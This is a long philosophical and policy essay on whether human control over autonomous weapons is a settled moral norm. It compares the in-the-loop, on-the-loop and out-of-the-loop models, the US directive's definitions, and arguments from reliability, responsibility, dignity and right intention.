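# Human control over weapons: whether the rule is a settled moral norm or likely to change, and how to tell

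## What the human-in-the-loop standard requires and what "settled" can mean

Human control over weapons is the idea that a person should make, or at least govern, the decision to use lethal force. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have endorsed it in various wordings since the early 2010s, when weapons that find and attack targets by themselves became a subject of public policy. Its best-known form is the demand for a "human in the loop", the loop being the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. People disagree about what the demand includes. Some also consider it a moral principle that no improvement in machines could overturn, while others consider it a sensible precaution for as long as machines make too many mistakes.

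### One strike, three positions for the human

Suppose a small attack drone is flying towards a military truck while an operator several kilometres away watches the video feed. Three seconds before impact, jamming cuts the radio link. What the drone should do next depends on the role its designers intended the human to have.

The human-in-the-loop standard requires a person to approve each attack before it happens. If the operator had already chosen this truck and ordered the strike, the drone may finish its dive, because the approval came first and the software is only steering. If she was still deciding, the drone must break off, because nobody can now approve the attack. The standard requires only that approval, so if a school bus pulls up beside the truck in those last three seconds, the strike still counts as approved by a human in the loop, even though the operator cannot call it off.

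With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Here the software picked the truck, and the operator's only role is to intervene if necessary, which jamming makes impossible. If the drone continued its attack after losing the link, nobody would be on the loop for the last three seconds, so a designer who takes the position seriously must make it abort when the link fails. On this point, supervision depends more on the radio link than prior approval does.

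With a human out of the loop, the system attacks without anyone approving or supervising at the time, so the lost link makes no difference. If the truck drives off, the drone may look for another that fits the description in its software.

Real weapons come close to each end of this range. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes), which could keep pursuing a target selected by its operator after the connection failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their course without a signal. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly find, choose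 and attack a target without an operator. The last three seconds of all these flights might look the same to someone on the ground, but the flights differ in who or what chose the target, and when.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon system, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes. The definition most often used instead comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that binds the US armed forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A person still activates the system but does not pick the target. The first edition, from 2012, said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new edition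 dropped the word "human", but this changes little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target (CNAS 2021), so "engage" covers more than pulling a trigger. Software can perform many of those actions without making the weapon autonomous. The Department of Defense has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, for weapons meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target. The group must be a particular one, such as a specific formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

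The definition therefore depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that was attacking radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets it, as Just Security notes. A far more sophisticated drone does not meet it if an operator picks every target.

The official categories match the loop terms only roughly. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service equates autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop, but the directive also counts "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous, and those have a human on the loop. The boundary between the categories can also blur during a mission. In a Just Security example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones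 may then hunt the tanks one by one, the commander has in effect only described the targets, and the drones decide what fits the description.

These rules also cover the drone with the lost link. The Department of Defense addressed that case expressly in the 2012 edition, which barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from responding to lost communications by selecting and engaging targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 edition is more general and requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to stop or seek further input from an operator.

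### Why control and judgment differ from approval

"Meaningful human control", the phrase most campaigners and many governments prefer, concerns the quality of a person's involvement, not just whether someone approved the attack. The involvement must be informed and effective, not merely formal. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the phrase has no universally accepted definition, but the accounts they survey share a core requirement that the person understand what the system is doing, have enough time to choose, and be able to change the outcome.

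An approval can fail that test. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), a study of how military practice shapes what states regard as acceptable, found that operators of air defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to authorise force and may not understand how the system works. An operator in that position who trusts the screen and presses the button has approved the attack but has hardly controlled it. The test can also be met without anyone approving each shot. For example, a ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes, over empty water, against incoming missiles has a fair claim to meaningful control because he knows what it will fire at and can turn it off.

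The American phrase is even looser. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander may exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding whether to use the weapon, where, and against what. The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve each attack, because the Department applies it to autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, and by definition nobody individually approves an autonomous weapon's targets.

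US officials deliberately leave open how much human judgment is appropriate. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, sets out their view that the amount varies with the system, the mission and even the function within one weapon. A defence against incoming drones, for example, may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition over a city. In March 2026 the US delegation to the treaty talks in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The wording matters because control is a continuing relation between a person and what a machine does, whereas a judgment can be complete hours before the weapon strikes.

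The drawback of this flexibility is ambiguity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the American standard has lacked a clear definition, and Just Security finds "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. Officials sometimes add to the confusion. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. It lets the Department field autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding, and it exempts some supervised defensive systems even from that review. Either the official was mistaken or he used "in the loop" to mean something much weaker than approval of each attack.

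### Four versions of the rule

Since people use the same phrase for quite different demands, it helps to give each demand a letter.

(A) A human remains responsible for every use of force.

(B) Humans set and limit the targets, place and time of an attack.

(C) A person approves each attack.

(D) A person decides on any nuclear launch.

Only C is a human-in-the-loop rule in the strict sense. Version A covers who answers for an attack, but not who or what carries it out. The drone that flies on after jamming and finds a truck by itself is compatible with A, as long as a commander answers for launching it. This largely explains why states find A easy to accept. In 2019, for example, the group of government experts that meets in Geneva on autonomous weapons adopted guiding principles under which, according to the Lieber Institute, humans cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. An attack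 might also satisfy C without satisfying A. An operator might approve a strike because the software gave her a false picture, and it could then be unfair to hold her responsible for the result.

Version B lets the drone choose a truck, provided that it looks only for military trucks in this valley for the next twenty minutes. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as A News explains in its account of the Geneva talks. B allows this uncertainty within limits that people have set, as does the directive's safeguard about time and area. The wider the limits, the less B restrains anyone. An order to attack any vehicle along a whole front for a month would comply with B's wording but do very little to serve its purpose.

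Version C depends on what counts as one attack. If one approval can cover a whole tank formation, C becomes more like B as the formation grows or breaks up.

Version D is the narrowest because it covers only one kind of weapon, but for that weapon it is as strict as C. Anyone who accepts C for all weapons must also accept D. Someone can accept D without accepting C, however, and legislators have already separated the two. According to NOTUS, the Senate's 2026 defence authorisation bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide on a nuclear strike, but would require only the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" when AI is used to plan other attacks.

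### Where the standard came from

The vocabulary took shape within about a year. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy on 21 November 2012, with the stated aim of reducing failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. That same month, "Losing Humanity", a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop and called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. According to Liu and Xu, the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of the United Nations discussions. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom some writers credit with the concept, published a theory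 of it in 2018. The standard therefore came from both a military that wanted weapons to do what commanders intended and campaigners who wanted to prevent certain weapons from ever being built.

### Three senses of "settled"

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group accepts and expects its members to follow. Calling a norm settled can mean any of three things.

The rule that a person should approve each attack may be morally fixed, meaning that it is justified however well machines perform. If so, a person should approve each attack even when the machine would kill fewer civilians by acting alone. The rule could also be well justified today without being morally fixed, if the case for it depends on today's error rates.

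A norm is socially robust if people widely accept and follow it, and if it can survive violations and incentives to abandon it. C would be socially robust if armed forces kept to it even when jamming made it a disadvantage or an enemy had dropped it, and if others condemned those who gave it up.

Finally, a norm is legally established if it binds states through a treaty or customary international law, meaning practices that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Bode counts human control as a "soft" legal norm because states have affirmed it in declarations and lists of principles, but that does not make it legally established in the sense used here. No treaty yet contains specific rules on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 the states meeting in Geneva extended their talks to 2028 without deciding whether any result would be binding.

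A rule can be legally established, socially robust or morally valid without being the other two. A speed limit that most drivers ignore is legally established but not socially robust, and it is not a moral truth, since a slightly different number would have worked as well. Queueing at a bus stop is socially robust in many places where no law requires it, and few people would call it a moral truth. On most people's view today, the rule against owning slaves was morally valid in 1700, even though law and custom in much of the world allowed slavery. Evidence for one kind of settledness is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a lopsided United Nations vote for C would not prove that C is morally fixed, and armies might ignore C even if a sound philosophical argument supported it.

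The claim that a rule is "likely to change" is a prediction, which is separate from the value judgment that it ought to change. Suppose both sides in a war abandon the human-in-the-loop standard because jamming makes approval impossible at the decisive moment. The prediction would have come true, but whether they were right to abandon the standard would remain an open question. Or suppose machines become much better than soldiers at distinguishing legitimate targets from others, so that the best argument for the standard no longer holds. Then perhaps the standard ought to go, but armies might keep it for decades out of habit or distrust.

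A rule can also change while its wording stays the same. Bode argues that patterns of use define what the norm of human control means, so that "appropriate" judgment may come to mean less and less as practice shifts, even if no government announces a new policy. The hardware can stay the same too. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security reports that in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final call on each target. An army that used the drone this way could move from version C to version B by rewriting its operating procedure.

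## Moral arguments: would the case for human control survive better machines?

Whether an army does wrong when it stops having people approve each target depends on why their approval mattered. A contingent objection to autonomous weapons rests on present facts, such as the software's error rate, and lapses if those facts change. An in-principle objection would stand even if the weapons made fewer errors than people. Campaigners often make both kinds of objection without separating them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, declared on its website that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". In the full statement, reproduced in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), the coalition also objects that robots cannot understand context or distinguish soldiers from civilians adequately, which are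 faults that engineers might one day correct.

An invented example helps separate the two kinds of objection. An army carries out 1,000 strikes with an operator approving each one, and 40 of them hit wrong targets, such as a farmer's tractor or a family car. In 1,000 similar strikes, the army's autonomous weapons hit 10 wrong targets. Both sets of strikes achieve the same military result, the mistakes are equally deadly, and the army knows all this. Any objection that still applies to the autonomous weapons is an objection in principle.

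In this example, requiring human approval means that 30 more targets are wrongly struck. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any case against these weapons must outweigh strong moral reasons in their favour, which remain even if one ignores cost and any advantage over rivals.

### Machines that make fewer mistakes

The argument from unreliability starts from the moral premise that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It adds the factual premise that machines are worse at this than people. In the example, the factual premise is false, so the argument gives no reason to forbid the autonomous weapons. It counts against the operators instead, since anyone who cares about wrong targets should prefer 10 of them to 40.

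The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks real machines could reach this point. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he requires only that they perform better than the average human soldier, and he bases his view of that soldier mainly on a 2006 Iraq War study by the US Army Surgeon General's office. Troops admitted to war crimes, said they had seen others that nobody reported, and often did not know what a war crime was. Machines do not get tired or frightened, and they do not avenge dead friends. MacIntosh, a philosopher who defends fire-and-forget weapons, goes further. He argues that we could build robots that apply the law without bias, while we have to accept people as they are.

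The Iraq study is good evidence that humans set a low bar, but it doesn't show that any machine does better. It also isn't about the relevant people. Under the human-in-the-loop standard, the drone is controlled by an operator at a screen rather than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, and she often has help from the same recognition software that an autonomous weapon would use. Her typical faults are slowness and too much trust in the software, rather than rage. To win the argument over approval, Arkin's machine has to do better than the operator and her software working together.

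Also, an error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will disguise his tanks as something else, or park them beside something else. And while 40 operators make mostly unrelated mistakes, a flaw in a software release is present in every drone that runs it, so two systems with the same average error rate could do very different amounts of harm on their worst days. These are good reasons for an army to test for longer and to distrust a low error rate from a test range. But they are still contingent, because they would not justify refusing a weapon that had proved safer in the conditions where the army meant to use it.

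The unreliability argument supports whichever of the four versions of the rule produces the fewest wrong strikes. For a weapon that works well in open desert but badly in towns, that may be B, the rule that people set and limit the targets, place and time. The argument supports C, the rule that a person approves each attack, only if the operator catches more errors than she introduces by overruling the software when it is right. If she introduces more than she catches, it counts against C.

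### Who answers for a wrongful death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gave the best-known argument that does not depend on error rates. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error; perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft is autonomous.

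His argument has two premises. The first is that an army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow regards this as the least respect we owe an enemy, because otherwise we treat him like vermin. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and the law cannot deter war crimes without someone to prosecute. Some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but Sparrow objects to weapons that make such deaths typical.

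The second premise is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. The programmers cannot be if they warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and a system that learns from experience may also do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a more natural choice, since we blame an artillery officer for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks that if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be blamed for choices she did not control. Holding the machine itself responsible would require that we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person. We would have to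 mourn it as we mourn a soldier, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

Critics have attacked the second premise in two ways. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* holds that the argument presupposes something incoherent and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The charge of incoherence has some force. If a weapon makes decisions for its own reasons, it is odd to say that it cannot answer for them, and if it only runs a program, the people who wrote and launched the program should answer for what it does. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses whether robots could be built to respond to blame, which would give courts something like a defendant.

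Sparrow answers the dilemma with the example of a child soldier. A child with a rifle makes real choices that his commander does not control, but he is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects machines to become like this, more than tools but less than responsible agents, and to stay that way. The example is good, but it also suggests a way out of the dilemma. Most of us blame a commander who sends children to fight, both for recruiting them and for the massacre that follows. Although he did not choose the victims, he gave rifles to children who could not be trusted to choose. A commander who launches a machine with aims of its own seems to be in much the same position.

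Making weapons more accurate does not affect the responsibility-gap objection, while making them more independent strengthens it, at least until they become moral persons. Sparrow himself considers existing autonomous weapons comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. If the weapons in the invented example run a fixed program with a known error rate of 1 in 100, the commander accepted that risk when she launched them, and she can answer for the 10 wrong strikes as an artillery officer answers for stray shells. The objection would rule out these weapons only if they had learned in the field to pick targets that nobody intended. It is therefore an objection in principle, but it applies to a kind of machine that armies may never want.

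The argument directly supports A, the rule that a human remains responsible for every use of force. Sparrow thinks requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that this solution would last, because fighting gets faster and enemies attack the radio links that approval needs. He also thinks approval doesn't always preserve responsibility, since a pilot may fire at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile.

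MacIntosh reports, and resists, a separate argument for putting a person at the very end of the process. According to this argument, the moment before a weapon takes effect is the last chance to reconsider, so an army that has no human deciding at that point arguably abdicates its responsibility. But a gunner cannot call back a shell either, and few people conclude that she has abdicated responsibility. Whether a last look does any good is also a matter of fact. In the invented example, the figure of 40 already includes any benefit from the operators' second thoughts.

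### Control that ends at launch

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, makes the fullest recent case for leaving responsibility with the people who deploy a weapon. He defends some "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. His opponents demand human control over each attack. He calls this a disguised ban on weapons that select their own targets, because they can never comply. The demand would also outlaw automatic missile defences, which few people oppose.

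Wood argues that people can exercise control before launch by limiting what the weapon can hit. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors but enemy tanks are still out. She can require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, load a list of markings it must not strike, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. Nobody watches the weapon in flight, but each step prevents some of the mistakes it could make.

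Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where humans set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood says human involvement matters in the first rather than the second. If a combatant wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and launches a weapon able to do it, the weapon extends her will, and each hit is her doing. A hit on a bulldozer is also her doing if she knew it could happen. Wood compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing that civilians may be inside.

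Wood thinks decision-support systems, the software that proposes targets for a person to accept or reject, can damage human control more than an autonomous weapon does, even though they keep a human in the loop. The person sees the recommendation first, and it influences everything she thinks afterwards. If she trusts the system more than herself, she will tend to defer to it, and in doing so she offloads her will onto the software. Wood does not claim that all such systems have this effect, since design and training make a difference. But if he is right about some of them, an army could comply with C on every strike and have less human control than an army that complied only with B.

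Wood assumes that armies act in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and does not say that armies ought to use off-the-loop weapons. Excluding weapons that learn narrows his disagreement with Sparrow, who worried about machines that revise their own aims.

His idea of control has a weak point. He writes that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his weapon, though not over where the bullets land, and uses that control criminally. Elsewhere he says that control requires competence, so that the user can reasonably foresee the outcome, and the man firing blindly can foresee very little. If the first statement is right, almost any launch order would count as control. The second is more plausible, and it makes control depend on how predictable the weapon is in the place where the commander sends it. This is a demanding form of B that rules out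 very wide limits.

Military practice offers a model for this kind of control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that commanders should direct autonomous systems roughly as they direct people under "mission command", a practice with Prussian origins in which the leader states the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves the execution to subordinates. The analogy is helpful for B but awkward for A, because a drone, unlike a lieutenant, cannot answer at a court martial for exceeding its orders. The share of responsibility that mission command passes down to the lieutenant must therefore return to the commander.

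### What the other 990 targets are owed

The arguments from unreliability and the responsibility gap mainly concern wrongful killings. Some opponents of autonomous weapons object just as much to strikes that hit the right target. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, and Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, helped bring this objection into the public debate in 2012 and 2013. On this view, killing a person is compatible with his dignity only if another person has considered whether he should die. A machine cannot consider this, so autonomous killing wrongs even a legitimate target, however accurate the machine is.

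Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, developed a version of the argument but allowed that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings. In his critics' summary, autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect.

Two of those critics, Jenkins and Purves, reply in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) that the difference is an illusion. An artillery crew that shells a map reference twenty kilometres away does not consider any of the people there as individuals, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. If these weapons are acceptable, a lack of individual consideration cannot be what makes autonomous weapons wrong. Sparrow can largely accept the comparison with mines, because in 2007 he had already condemned anti-personnel mines on the ground that nobody takes responsibility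 for who dies. The artillery example is harder for him to answer, because few people who object to autonomous weapons want to abolish artillery.

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley, knowing that a tank company is there, has decided to attack those people, even if a defender of human control might say that only a gunner decides to shell them at that moment. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter to a combatant whether a machine or a human kills him. One possible explanation is based on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other because they all accept the same terms. Perhaps a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked only to other soldiers, who, unlike machines, can understand what they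 are taking from him. This would distinguish the drone from the howitzer only if the drone itself does the killing, because if the commander kills him using the drone, he has still been killed by another soldier.

That leaves the possibility that respect is partly a matter of convention. Showing someone the sole of a shoe is not intrinsically insulting, but doing it on purpose is an insult where people regard it as one. Similarly, if most people find death by machine revolting, an army that uses such weapons anyway may show them contempt. Sparrow has also drawn on this revulsion. The argument does not depend on error rates, so it would still count against the weapons in the invented example. But it does depend on public feeling, which surveys can measure, and it could lapse if that feeling changes over time.

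Some campaigners relied on that feeling deliberately. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a campaigner's account from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), describes the hope that "almost universal repugnance" could drive a worldwide movement. The campaigner wanted to declare human control a new principle, consistent with just war theory and the laws of war but not necessarily derivable from them. Put this way, the principle gives someone who does not share the repugnance no further reason to accept it.

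The dignity argument fits C poorly, though it seems the natural support for it. If dignity requires an operator to consider the lives of the people she attacks, C is too weak. An air defence operator with two seconds to authorise an attack on an aircraft can hardly consider the people on board, and an operator who approves a formation of tanks as one target, as C may permit, has not considered each crew. C also requires human control over attacks on incoming missiles and unmanned drones, which the dignity argument can't justify because these targets have no dignity.

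### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offered two objections meant to hold however much engineering improves.

The first objection is that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if somebody could reduce such judgment to a list of rules, which nobody can do. It rests on the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 argument that however carefully we write a moral code, applying it mechanically will strike us as wrong in some cases. If he is right, the objection applies to every future machine as well as to present ones. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions replies that programmers do not have to write the rules, because a machine can infer patterns from a large set of examples. That reply has become stronger since 2015, now that engineers build most recognition software this way. Someone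 could still insist that a learned pattern is not judgment. Philosophical Disquisitions doubts that this defense will hold, on the grounds that claims about what a machine could never do tend to turn out false.

Even if the objection is sound, a machine's lack of judgment does not seem enough to rule it out if that lack has little effect on the results. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake: getting the facts wrong, carrying out a sound decision badly, and judging wrongly what morality requires. They concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds. In the invented example, the 10 wrong strikes include mistakes of all three kinds and are still fewer than 40. Philosophical Disquisitions makes the same point with a soldier of sound judgment who picks wrong targets 20% of the time and a machine without judgment that does so 5% of the time.

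Their second objection does not depend on results. A racist might join a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnicity he hates. Even if he attacks only enemy combatants and breaks no rules, most people feel that something is wrong with what he does. Another soldier might obey every rule but, being a sociopath, feel no moral reason for or against killing anyone. An army may fail to screen out a few such men, but deliberately recruiting them in large numbers would be disturbing. Purves and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons are like the sociopath. Right intention has been a requirement of the just war tradition since Augustine, and a machine has no intentions, good or bad, even when it hits the right target.

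The racist soldier is the weaker of the two analogies, because his hatred repels us and a machine has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this point to argue that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only ideal troops would be better in this respect. The sociopathic soldier is harder to dismiss, but he disturbs us partly because, as a person, he ought to care, and nobody expects that of an artillery shell. If an autonomous weapon is a tool in Wood's sense, the requirement to act for the right reasons applies to the commander, who can meet it.

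So the second objection supports C only if the weapon, and not its commander, does the killing. If the commander kills, B meets the objection. Even C doesn't guarantee that the objection is met, because the operator who presses the button could be a racist.

This argument does not support an absolute prohibition. On this argument, there is always a strong reason against letting autonomous weapons make life-or-death decisions, but that reason could be outweighed if the weapons were morally much better than soldiers. The objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would select its victims without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which does not select anyone. The argument's proponents nevertheless accept that the more discriminating mine would be an improvement in distinguishing soldiers from civilians. The reason for human control could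 therefore be permanent even if the rule requiring it is not morally fixed.

### Where a defender would give way

Suppose the moral reason for human control can be outweighed. Suppose also that leaving the human out wrongs every target a little, as the dignity and right-reasons arguments imply, and that human approval always avoids this wrong. Let *d* be how bad this wrong is, as a fraction of how bad it is to strike a wrong target. The 1,000 autonomous strikes are then as bad as 10 + 1,000*d* strikes on wrong targets, and the human-approved ones are as bad as 40. The autonomous weapons come out worse only if *d* is greater than 0.03. Someone who would forbid them must therefore think that about 33 disrespectful killings of legitimate targets are at least as bad as one strike on a family car.

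The responsibility gap works differently because it counts only against wrongful strikes. Suppose nobody can be held responsible for wrongful autonomous strikes, and this makes each one *w* times as bad as a wrongful strike for which somebody can. The autonomous weapons are then worse if 10*w* is greater than 40, which means *w* is greater than 4. These numbers are invented, and others would give different thresholds.

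| Wrong targets per 1,000 strikes (approved / autonomous) | *d* must exceed | *w* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 39 | 0.001 | 1.03 |
| 40 / 10 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 400 / 10 | 0.39 | 40 |

If there are 40 wrong targets with human approval and 39 without it, a defender of approval can easily keep that position, since approval adds only one wrong target. The army could not even be sure that its machines were better, because chance alone would often move a count of 40 up or down by about six. If the counts are 40 and 10, the difference is too large to be chance, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to keep approval. If they are 400 and 10, the defender has to accept 390 more wrong targets to keep approval, and I doubt that many would.

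These sums overstate the benefit of human approval. If half of the operators' approvals are two-second formalities that show the target no more respect than a machine would, approval avoids the wrong in only 500 strikes, and the threshold for *d* at 40 against 10 doubles to 0.06.

Sparrow presents responsibility as a condition of fighting justly, not as one consideration to weigh against others, so no error rate could excuse a weapon for which nobody can answer. This position is consistent, but it forbids such a weapon at 400 against 10 as firmly as at 40 against 39. It also supports A rather than C, since an army can often meet the condition by making a commander answer for the launch.

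Nuclear weapons are different because nobody can observe 1,000 launches and count the mistakes. Simulations can test a machine against the crises its designers thought of, but the false alarm that matters may be one they did not foresee. Because no record shows that a machine is safer, and a single error could kill millions of people, the argument from unreliability is enough to support D, the rule that a person decides on any nuclear launch. That argument is contingent, but it may well outlast the in-principle objections to a drone that hunts tanks.

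## Moral theory: fixed principles, rules that depend on facts, and moral change

An argument against autonomous weapons can depend on error rates and still rest on a permanent moral principle. For example, the claim that machines kill too many civilians relies on a measurement that may be out of date next year, but it also relies on the belief that killing civilians is wrong, which no drone trial could refute. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that every rule that depends on a fact also rests on a principle that does not depend on facts. If he was right, parts of the case for human control may be fixed while others change.

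### Cohen's argument about facts and principles

Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argues against John Rawls, who thought that even the first principles of justice depend on general facts about human life. Cohen defines a principle as a general directive that tells people what they ought or ought not to do, and a fact as any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

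Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the three premises as they appear in Cohen's later book. First, whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does. Second, the explanation includes a further principle, which a person would still hold if the fact were false. Third, the explanations cannot go on forever, because few people think there are infinitely many principles, and someone who never reached the end would not know why she held the principle she started with. So anyone who clearly understands why she holds her principles must hold at least one that rests on no fact.

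Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, repeat an example from Cohen. Suppose someone thinks we should keep promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep their word. This fact matters to her because she thinks we should help people pursue their projects, and she would think so even if promises didn't help them do so. If she thinks we should help because people need projects to be happy, she must also think we should promote people's happiness, and perhaps no fact supports that last principle.

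The argument can uncover what a defender of human control is committed to, but it does not show that her last principle is true, since people with mistaken views have last principles too.

Cohen also distinguishes fundamental principles from "rules of regulation", such as tax laws, which a society adopts for their effects. We judge those effects by fundamental principles, which we do not adopt for their effects. A rule of regulation can be important and binding, but it would be odd to expect it to hold in all conceivable circumstances.

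### What lies beneath "a person must approve each attack"

Someone who accepts C, the rule that a person approves each attack, might defend it like this:

1. A person must approve each attack, because operators working with software hit fewer wrong targets than the software does alone.
2. That fact supports the rule because an army must not kill more civilians than it needs to for the same military result.
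3. Civilians matter in this way because they take no part in the fighting and threaten nobody.
4. That matters because it is wrong to kill the innocent, meaning people who have done nothing to lose their protection against attack.

Most people would stop there. If the fact in line 1 is false, as in the invented example where operators hit 40 wrong targets and autonomous weapons hit 10, the principles in lines 2 and 4 still hold, but they now imply that the army should drop C. So someone who defends C only for this reason treats the principles as fixed but should give up the rule if the facts change.

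The argument from responsibility rests on a different ultimate principle, roughly that people must answer for those they kill. It supports C only if nobody could fairly be held responsible for an attack that no person had approved. Otherwise it supports only A, the rule that a human remains responsible for every use of force.

The dignity argument might ultimately rest on the principle that nobody may kill a person unless someone has considered whether he should die. To derive C from this principle, a defender of the argument also needs the factual premise that an operator who approves an attack considers the people it could kill.

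We can test whether C is a fundamental principle by imagining different facts. Suppose a missile with nobody on board is heading for a hospital, and waiting for human approval would let it through. Anyone who would let the defence system fire without approval does not hold C as a fundamental principle. Someone could consistently hold C as fundamental and let the missile hit the hospital, but such people must be rare. C therefore looks like a rule of regulation, meant to spare the innocent, keep somebody answerable, or make people think before they kill.

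C might still be morally fixed, because it could depend on facts of another kind. If C rested on the fact that no machine understands what death is, it would depend on a fact in Cohen's sense, but making weapons more accurate would not weaken it. A defender of C almost certainly relies on some facts, so the important question is whether engineers can change those facts.

### Could the chain end in a method instead?

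Ronzoni and Valentini accept the structure of Cohen's argument but dispute what kind of principle it must end with. They defend constructivism, which holds that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure produces them, such as asking what everyone affected could accept. A constructivist can say that we should follow the procedure because it lets us justify principles without claiming to know any independent moral facts. We should avoid that claim because nobody has proved or disproved that such facts exist, and because a theory should not assume more than we can plausibly claim to know. This last principle rests on no fact, as Cohen requires, but it concerns how to reason rather than directly how to act.

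On this view, C would be justified if people who might turn out to be operators, soldiers or villagers would all accept it, given what they know about machines. C would not have to rest on "do not kill the innocent" as an independent truth, though the same people would presumably accept a rule against killing the innocent as well.

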